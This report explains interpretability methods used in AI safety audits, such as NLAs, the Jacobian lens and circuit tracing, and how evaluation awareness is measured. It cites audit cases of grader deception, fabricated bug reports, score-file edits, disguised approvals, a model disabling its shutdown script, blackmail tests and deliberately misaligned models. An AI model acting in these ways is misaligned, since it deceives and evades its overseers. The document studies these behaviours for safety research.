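When researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The training seems to teach general patterns in how a model behaves, which another model can also learn, so the models probably didn't learn to examine their own internal states.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but made stronger models' predictions less accurate. The explanations included confident predictions that specific edits would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong.

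## Use in safety audits before release

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in simulated situations where it could do something dangerous. It publishes the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. Investigators often start from one strange transcript with only a vague idea of what caused it, and nobody has planted a behaviour for them to find. Summary methods have helped explain some of these transcripts. Anthropic also uses them to estimate how often a model represents a situation as a possible test without mentioning this in its output.

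### Russian replies to English prompts

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on the transcript, the explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and described the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. To test whether "vodka" had caused the switch, the researchers changed it to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian.

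They checked five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the explanations named each language. The explanations persistently named the language of the eventual reply long before the model wrote anything in it. They hardly ever named other foreign languages, so the NLA's occasional mentions of unrelated languages don't explain the result.

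The references often began before the prompt contained any plausible clue, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They thought some examples might pair a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to answer certain English prompts in Russian, and only faint traces of Russian in the translation would distinguish those prompts from others. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

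This is probably the best example of an NLA helping in a real audit, because the reading led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model. But the explanations didn't mention translated prompts, so the researchers had to work that out themselves. Karvonen and colleagues later found that language models could often guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also don't report retraining the model without the faulty examples, which would have shown whether those examples were the whole cause.

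The same researchers describe a second fault that NLAs helped them trace to training data. On some maths problems, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out the correct answer, such as 24, but kept writing a wrong one, such as 48. They already suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers, and the NLA helped them check this.

### A flag for the grader

During training, an automated grader often determines a model's reward, and the model can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, was told to complete a task without using macros. It wrote a script that used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top. According to the NLA's explanations, the model was thinking about a grader and meant the line to mislead it. The model's output mentioned neither the grader nor this intent.

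Anyone reading the script could see that the line was false. The NLA's explanation added a motive, which is harder to verify, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report an intervention on this transcript. Their supporting evidence is the toy experiment in which Opus 4.6 chose between odd and even numbers. That experiment makes it more believable that NLAs can read a model's beliefs about rewards, but it can't confirm the motive attributed to Mythos Preview.

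In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that these models, like Claude Opus 4.8, do a significant amount of reasoning about being graded and don't always put it into words. Mythos 5 also sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that it is overstepping. If so, instructions that only explain the rules would be unlikely to stop it. Anthropic is the only source for these claims.

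### Looking for suspicion in 50 tokens

Safety tests are informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In one well-known test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him. In one transcript, it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

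Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Opus 4.6 shows awareness of being evaluated. They generated NLA explanations for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls. A language model then judged whether each explanation indicated that Opus 4.6 was aware of being evaluated. If at least one of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model 97% of the time. A separate grader looked for awareness that Opus 4.6 had expressed openly.

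The researchers ran this on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. The NLA measure was above 5% on ten of the 16, and on seven of those ten, the model never said it suspected a test. It stated this suspicion more than 5% of the time only on the blackmail test. Anthropic gives two individual results: 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of software problems. On ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, the figure was below 1%.

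The 5% threshold comes from a small sample. The measure flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, or 4%, and the researchers treated this as an approximate noise level. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had detected a topic that was really present, but not a suspicion of being tested. The 26% on SWE-bench is hard to explain as noise, but a result just above 5% could be noise.

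What counts as awareness is also debatable. The grader accepted explanations such as "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a benchmark of hard science questions). Capability benchmarks appear widely online, so for them the measure may partly reflect recognition of a familiar format rather than awareness of being tested.

### Raising and lowering the suspicion

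No one can directly verify whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken that belief and looked at whether the NLA measure rose or fell to match. The comparison between evaluations and real use was the first such check.

For the second check, the researchers steered the model with a vector computed by subtracting its activations on a neutral prompt from its activations on a matching prompt that said it was being tested. They applied the vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical length of an activation. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the NLA measure and subtracting it lowered the measure, even where the model never mentioned a test. They also re-examined nine alignment evaluations from the original audit, in which auditors had subtracted the vector at increasing strengths. Six showed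 almost no awareness of testing before steering. On the other three, the NLA measure and the model's open statements that it was being tested both fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

The steering check is partly circular, because the researchers added a representation of testing to the activations and then confirmed that the NLA could find it. The drop in open statements is more useful evidence because it shows the vector also affected what the model said about being tested.

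In the third check, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. One GPQA question listed measurements of an unknown compound and four possible answers marked A to D. The new version began "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab" and asked which of the four fit. After the rewrites, the NLA measure was lower or unchanged on all 11 evaluations, although several differences were too small to rule out chance. The rewrites also removed the exam format, so this check can't distinguish a belief about being tested from recognition of a benchmark.

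Together, the checks are good evidence that the measure responds to something related to evaluation awareness. They don't show how strongly the model believes it is being evaluated, or whether that belief affects its behaviour.

### Why 26% is not a degree of belief

A result of 26% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 26% chance of a test, or that it believes it is being tested 26% of the time. The number depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose that each token independently has a 0.6% chance of producing an explanation that mentions a test. The share of transcripts with at least one such explanation is

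1 − (1 − 0.006)ⁿ

where n is the number of tokens sampled. This gives 6% for ten tokens, 26% for 50 and 70% for 200, although nothing about the model has changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare evaluations or conditions.

The blackmail test shows that the measure can also underestimate awareness. The NLA found awareness in fewer transcripts than the grader that read the model's text. Responses ran to thousands of tokens, and only a small part of each mentioned a test, so a random sample of 50 tokens often missed it. But the researchers also looked at tokens right next to such mentions, and the explanations there didn't mention a test, so sampling more tokens would not fully solve the problem. Since an NLA can miss a suspicion even while the model is writing it down, a low reading is only weak evidence that the model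 has no unstated suspicion.

A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The researchers object that the model could reread the whole conversation and notice clues it hadn't put together while acting, and that a deceptive model could lie. An NLA processes one activation at a time, so it has less opportunity to draw new conclusions. The researchers accept that linear probes might have the same advantages.

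### Removing "fake" from the blackmail test

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read a version of the blackmail scenario, before it had written anything. The lens's word lists included "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the announcement that the company would shut the model down. But the lists for early parts of the prompt also included "fake" and "fictional".

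To find out whether the suspicion affected the model's behaviour, the researchers chose 28 tokens related to artificial situations, such as "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark". They removed the directions for these tokens from the model's middle layers at every position, then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model openly called the scenario a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%), compared with none of the 180 runs without the change.

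This goes further than the NLA study because it measures an effect on behaviour. The model's reasoning also changed as expected. It had often opened by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics", but after the change it treated the shutdown as real. However, a model that can no longer represent "fake" may become more gullible in general, and the modified model was compared only with the unmodified one. Removing 28 unrelated words would have been a helpful control. In most of the modified runs, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour in the original test mostly did not depend on believing it was being tested.

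### Words on the list when a model cheats

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on transcripts from the audits of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

| Model | What the model did | Words in the list | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Failed to find a bug in a codebase and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery | "panic", then "fake" | At the comma where it changed course, then on the verb "add" |
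| Opus 4.6 | Edited a score file instead of improving the system it was working on | "realistic", "manipulation" | In the sentence where it decided to edit, and on the false values |
| Opus 4.6 | Had a second agent approve its action and presented this as a human's approval | "fake" and "fraud", then "unsafe" | In the message it wrote, then as it acted |
| Opus 4.5 | Ignored fabricated search results about Anthropic | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | Inside the search results |

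The misconduct in the first three cases is visible in the transcript, so an auditor wouldn't need the lens to discover it, but the lens can help distinguish deception from an honest mistake. A model that edits a score file might have misunderstood the task, but that is less likely if "manipulation" is near the top of the lens's list as the model types the numbers. The researchers don't report testing these readings with interventions, and, as Nanda warned, the lists probably contain many false positives.

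In the Opus 4.5 case, the model left out search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The list suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate an AI agent. This makes the omission look less like an attempt to protect the company. The results were fabricated, but the model also replaced them with made-up progress in interpretability. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, words such as "honest" and "transparency" appeared in the list.

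### Two models misaligned on purpose

The lens also picked up signs of misalignment on ordinary prompts in two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained the first model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and became more broadly misaligned. A final stage of safety training made it behave well in chat but not as a coding agent.

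Gurnee and colleagues gave each stage of this model 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a function that checks credit-card numbers. They made the response begin with "I" and counted how often words like "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were in the top ten at that token. These words almost never appeared in a version without the special training. They were common after the document stage, more common after the coding stage, and less common after safety training.

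That pattern fits with the words reflecting a tendency to cheat. But the words were already common before the model had practised cheating, so they may partly reflect the text it was trained on. Counting them is therefore a doubtful way to estimate how much a model will misbehave.

The second model was the one from the auditing game, trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the Jacobian lens's top 25 at the start of the model's responses, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens didn't find them in the misaligned model. This is a good result for the Jacobian lens because SAEs had failed to help agents find the same objective.

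However, the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to recognise that "reward" mattered in a list that also contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant". The researchers also had a clean model for comparison, which made their task easier. For a new commercial model, the closest equivalent might be an earlier version with the same problem.

### From experiments to a regular score

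In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools for investigating behaviour. Its system card for Mythos Preview has separate sections on measuring unspoken evaluation awareness, suppressing the model's internal representations of it, and unspoken awareness of graders. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of that card, Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor training transcripts.

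By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting a score based on these readings for successive models. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the scoring in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

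These figures aren't comparable with those for Opus 4.6, where a single mention in 50 explanations was enough to count. The new score is meant to show that awareness influenced a choice, which is a stronger claim. Yet in CHIVE, explanations from NLAs and other tools almost never identified what had caused a behaviour. Anthropic's investigator may have better tools, but a judge's opinion that a reading is connected to a choice can't replace an experiment that removes the awareness and repeats the test. cheema similarly criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

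It is also unclear how much the readings affect Anthropic's conclusions. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which concerned the models' behaviour. Anthropic kept the estimate at "low" for Opus 5.5 and for Mythos 5.2, despite Mythos 5.2's higher awareness score. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with the estimate for Mythos 5.2.

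### What outsiders can check

All of the audit readings above come from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models. Outsiders can test the methods on open models, as Nanda's team did with the Jacobian lens, but they can't check a reading from Claude's activations without access to them. Outside evaluators may also be studying a different question. METR (2026), an independent organisation, tested Opus 5.5 before release, using five tasks and ten business days of API access. It studied whether the model would speed up AI research and did not attempt to assess its alignment.

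Anyone who can use a model can still measure how its behaviour changes when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task on which models often take a forbidden shortcut, and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures cover a single environment. But they give an estimate of the size and direction of the effect on that task, which a count of suspicious transcripts doesn't.

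OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use activations to monitor deployed models. OpenAI has published a study of evaluation awareness based on behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The models did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well because they were being tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

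This differs from the result for Fable 5.2, though the line added in that experiment also stated that the benchmark measured the model's behaviour. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, auditors should pay more attention to what a model infers a test is measuring than to whether it detects that it is being tested. NLA explanations sometimes contain this information, for example when they describe a situation as a safety evaluation or name a particular benchmark, but it is lost if a grader records only whether a transcript is "aware".

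## When a summary suffices and when a circuit is needed

In one case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used an NLA and an attribution graph on the same transcript. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when the result was wrong or surprising. In this transcript, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. Its system prompt said that users couldn't see tool outputs for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately.

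The number is correct, but the user would wrongly believe it came from the tool. We can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model misread the output, deliberately hid the discrepancy, or worked out 491 itself and relied on that.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first read the NLA's explanations, which suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's result. At the token where the model misreported the result, the explanations also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was wrong. Explanations at earlier tokens didn't, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy as it wrote the number and had not planned to deceive.

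They then computed an attribution graph for the reply, using SAE features. Features for "ends in 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool ran, which supports the idea that the model had already computed an answer. The model drew on both numbers when it replied. A feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output promoted 492, but the "ends in 91" feature from the earlier calculation outweighed it.

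An NLA could hardly have established that last point, because it describes one activation at a time. It can show that 491 is present at one token and 492 at another, but not how much each contributes to the reply. The graph doesn't settle the question of deception. The conclusion about deception depends on where certain words appeared in the NLA's explanations, and in the blackmail test the NLA missed a suspicion that the model was writing down at the time. So the absence of the word "deception" from the explanations at earlier tokens is weak evidence that the model had no plan to deceive.

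The graph is also only an estimate of cause and effect. The researchers don't report suppressing the "ends in 91" features to see whether the model then answers 492. Another test, which wouldn't need access to the model's internals, would be to give the model a calculation it can't do without the tool. If it ignored the tool earlier because it already had an answer, it should repeat the tool's wrong result this time.

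### Proposing an explanation and testing it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses, then checking them with more resource-intensive methods. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar distinction in their joint review of circuit research, using an analogy with biology. Careful records of finches' beaks helped inspire the theory of evolution, but biologists needed targeted experiments to develop and confirm their ideas.

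The review counts attribution graphs among the tools that suggest hypotheses. In the 491 case, the graph made the hypothesis more precise, but only an intervention could have tested it directly.

Whether a summary is enough depends on what the investigator needs to know next. When Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to English prompts, the explanations suggested a belief about the user's native language. The next step was to search the training data, and a circuit would have added little. In the 491 case, the model clearly had access to both numbers, but a more accurate description of either activation wouldn't have shown which number determined its answer.

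### What a summary leaves out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list three things that NLAs can't currently reveal: the algorithms a model uses, the geometry of its representations, and how representations combine across layers. Addition involves all three. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry.

To see how this could work, look at the helix from one end, so that it appears as a circle, and suppose that ten numbers make a full turn. Then 57 sits at 0.7 of a turn and 39 at 0.9. Adding the two angles gives 1.6 turns, which is the same position as 0.6, so the sum ends in 6. A network that stores the sine and cosine of each angle can combine them with the identity

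cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and a similar one for the sine. An explanation of the activation after "57 + 39 =" might correctly state that the sum ends in 6, but a reader would learn nothing about the rotation.

An attribution graph can also miss the geometry of a model's representations. Training encourages transcoders to preserve the information in an activation but not its geometry, and Lindsey and colleagues find that transcoders can "shatter" structures such as a helix. In their graphs of addition, the features look more like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of inputs. A circuit for a single prompt may also not be enough to reveal a general algorithm, which researchers usually find by comparing many related prompts. Graphs also don't readily explain why a model did *not* give a different answer, because the connections that suppressed the alternative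 are hard to identify.

Another weakness of NLAs as evidence is that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. A probe or an SAE applies a simple operation to the activation, so it has less capacity to add information that isn't there. But these tools look for concepts stored as directions, while an NLA could in principle read information stored in a more complicated form.

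A model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A model might be unable to describe its trigger even though other methods that examine its internals can detect it. The verbalizer starts as a copy of that model, so it could have the same limitation. The researchers call this concern speculative and say it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far. Their experience is only mildly reassuring, since auditors would seldom notice what an NLA had failed to mention.

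The Jacobian lens has already had a gap of this kind, since its word lists left out the character count behind Claude Sonnet 4.5's line breaks. Circuit tracing wouldn't necessarily find a backdoor that a summary missed, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no suitable prompt to trace.

### Cheaper circuits

If circuits took as little work as summaries, investigators would have less need to choose between them. Some researchers have tried to automate reading the graph, which is the slowest step. Patel and colleagues give a language model the descriptions of a graph's features and have it sort them into supernodes. For 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, it produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas. They then annotated 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out the ones worth a person's attention. Here they used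 circuits for exploration, which is normally done with summaries.

*ADAG* goes a little further by checking its groups against behaviour. It found clusters of features responsible for a jailbreak that makes Llama 3.1 8B give harmful advice, and steering with them changed the model's behaviour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also reduces the work of labelling supernodes, but proposes no new way of computing the graph. Making a graph faster to read doesn't remove its error nodes or explain its frozen attention patterns. The prompts about capitals are also an easy test, because a language model can predict the middle step.

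CircuitLens, the second method in *Circuit Insights*, uses fragments of circuits to write better feature labels. The usual procedure marks the tokens on which a feature is active, but the cause of that activity may lie earlier in the text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore compute how much an earlier token s contributes to the feature at token t through each attention head:

contribution = α(t, s) × e · ( V x(s) )

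Here α(t, s) is how strongly the head attends from t to s, x(s) is the residual stream at s, V is the matrix that converts what the head reads into what it writes, and e is the feature's encoder direction. The method hides the tokens that contribute little and has a language model describe what remains.

One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is active on things with no obvious common theme. The tokens that contribute to its activity show that it responds to something the text has already mentioned or points to with words like "this" or "the latter". Another feature, in layer 21, is active on "on" and certain verbs. It mainly makes the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", which wouldn't be clear from its activity alone.

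CircuitLens used 24 million tokens of text, about 1% of the amount used for the standard labels, and produced labels of similar and sometimes better quality. But it still needs a dataset and a language model to write the descriptions, and tracing a feature's effects takes a forward and a backward pass for every generated token. The labels were also poor predictors of how a feature changes the model's output, as were those from every other method compared. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect this is because the model has so much redundancy that steering a single feature rarely has much effect. CircuitLens therefore provides a better-labelled dictionary of features, which improves the summary but doesn't trace how the model produced a particular output.

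### Replacing interventions with regression

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, change how researchers find the connections in the first place. Most circuit-finding methods estimate what would happen to the output if each connection carried a different signal, which takes extra passes through the model. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on each of many inputs, saves the activations, and works out which earlier features best predict each later one. If the columns of Z(i) and Z(j) hold the features' activities at an earlier and a later layer, it finds the matrix A that minimises

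‖Z(j) − Aᵀ Z(i)‖² + λ ‖A‖₁

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This penalty sets most of them to zero, and each remaining entry is a connection. The order of the layers determines which way it points.

The researchers tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from a benchmark of small transformers whose true circuits are known. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effects of interventions, and with EAP-ig, a more accurate variant. They counted a missing or wrongly added connection as an error.

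| Method | Average errors per circuit | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | about 60 s |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s |

The standard version of CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-ig and took a third of the time. About 81% of its errors were missing connections, so the connections it reports are fairly reliable, at least in the small models tested.

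CircuitLasso does not intervene on the model, so, like the regression alternative to the Jacobian lens, it can connect two features that tend to occur together even if neither affects the other. When Yin and colleagues applied it to SAE features in GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst with one for words ending in "-self". They think this probably reflects how often the two appear in the same sentence. They also worry about a path from eating to hunger, since people usually get hungry before they eat. That path may not be a problem, because a model could well infer hunger from a mention of eating.

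Yin and colleagues warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. But removing features from the GPT-2 circuit affected the model's predictions about as expected, in line with results for an older, intervention-based method.

The speed advantage was larger on SAE features in bigger models. For a classifier that predicts people's professions from biographies, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to find the relevant features in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 908 for the older method. Neither time includes the manual work of picking out the features related to gender. Removing those features and retraining gave an accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 96.0%. But this experiment ranked features at only one layer, so it shows that regression finds useful features quickly and provides little evidence about tracing circuits. Yin and colleagues trace a full circuit through SAE features only in GPT-2 small.

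CircuitLasso also differs from an attribution graph in that it normally gives one circuit for a whole dataset, which is useful for finding how a model usually handles a task. Applying it to the rigged-tool case would require many similar transcripts, and the result still wouldn't establish why the model wrote 491 in this one.

### Judging methods by what they achieve

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into circuits. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

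The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the vector from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them. The researchers did not need to understand how the model recognised tests to run this experiment. The result depends on the vector not causing misbehaviour in some other way, and Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

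Sometimes reading a model's reasoning and changing its prompt is enough, and neither a summary nor a circuit is needed. Nanda's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

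The team is pessimistic about complete explanations because the approximation errors of learned dictionaries show no sign of disappearing, and because networks often compensate for damage. When researchers disable one component, others may perform its function, which makes the component look less important than it was.

A risk of measurable tasks is that researchers get better at them without getting closer to the real goal. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss real strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the change of direction, treats this as the main danger of the approach.

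*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the deeper objection that understanding a model and improving some measure of its behaviour are separate aims, and a method can achieve one without the other. If researchers have to beat simpler methods on a task, they will drop work that improves their understanding but doesn't raise the score. The essay argues that NLAs probably fail at both aims, because nobody can trace a claim back to part of an activation and the verbalizer can invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for. It concludes that researchers should commit to one of the two aims.

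Google DeepMind responds that a task can itself measure understanding. For example, investigators could try to find a hidden goal, or predict the result of an intervention before running it. This is a good but incomplete reply. CHIVE, a task of this kind, exposed a weakness in NLAs that reconstruction scores might not have revealed, but only because it included a transcript-only baseline.

### The case for complete understanding

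In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI speaking only for himself, defends the older goal of tracing circuits. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger lets a programmer see at once that several assumptions were wrong. A similar tool for models would matter most for questions that behaviour can't settle, such as whether a model is scheming against its developers.

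The other argument is that advanced AI may be very different from today's models, and a safety method is more likely to keep working, or to fail with some warning, if people know why it works. Nanda's team could suppress evaluation awareness in the next model with another vector, but without knowing why this works, they would have little idea when it will stop working.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress. Researchers can remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the model still performs the task. Current techniques score zero on the strictest tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. A well-known circuit from 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, few enough to understand in a day. To do so,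 the group trained new models designed to have simple circuits. Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models, but the result so far applies only to networks that nobody would deploy.

One commenter on the post doubts that the goal is possible, because a capable model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even a perfect answer to one narrow question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines it. The commenter adds that if "ambitious" only means finding more robust explanations than other methods do, it is no longer clearly distinct from pragmatic work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford web page, is more hopeful. It argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. These properties make experiments much easier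 to repeat, but they don't make the rules a trained network follows any simpler, because people built the training process, not those rules.

Another commenter gives what may be the best reason to continue some ambitious interpretability work. If developers use a probe or an NLA to decide which models to keep, they favour models whose bad intentions the tool can't detect, and training directly against the tool would make this worse. A full explanation of those intentions might let developers correct the cause instead, and might also be harder to fool. Nobody has shown this yet, because nobody has such an explanation for a large model.

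### Training an assistant to do the interpreting

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Predictive Concept Decoders* and *ADAG*, thinks that pragmatic work pays too little attention to how networks build complex computations from simpler ones, and that ambitious work is indirect and possibly hopeless. As a third approach, Steinhardt proposes training an AI assistant on a task that it can't do well without learning something important about a model's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions or identifying which neurons to remove to turn off a behaviour.

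The assistant could then absorb far more detail than a person can, which answers part of the objection to Gao. It would still answer specific questions, and people can often check those answers. It should also improve with more data and computing power, which don't speed up a person reading attribution graphs in the same way.

It is hard to find a task that requires knowledge of a model's internals. Predicting the effects of prompt edits doesn't seem to, since the models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to do so probably learned only general patterns of behaviour. Predicting the effects of replacing an activation should be a better task, because the answer depends more directly on what is inside the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly hope that models that translate between activations and English might eventually report which earlier tokens shaped an activation, or how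 steering would change the output, without anyone running the experiment.

People would then have to trust the assistant. Golimblevskaia and colleagues raise this objection to labelling features with language models, which they say replaces one black box with another. Steinhardt proposes forcing the assistant's knowledge through something a person can inspect, like the short list of concepts in a predictive concept decoder. Logical formulas could eventually replace the list and also express how concepts combine. However, people may not understand a list even if they can inspect it, as the decoder's "Jeff" and "Luis" labels showed.

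Steinhardt also suggests having assistants make claims that people can test. For the rigged tool, a useful claim would be that suppressing the "ends in 91" features makes Opus 4.6 report 492. Anyone with access to the model's activations could check this claim with one experiment, whether it came from an assistant, an NLA or a graph.
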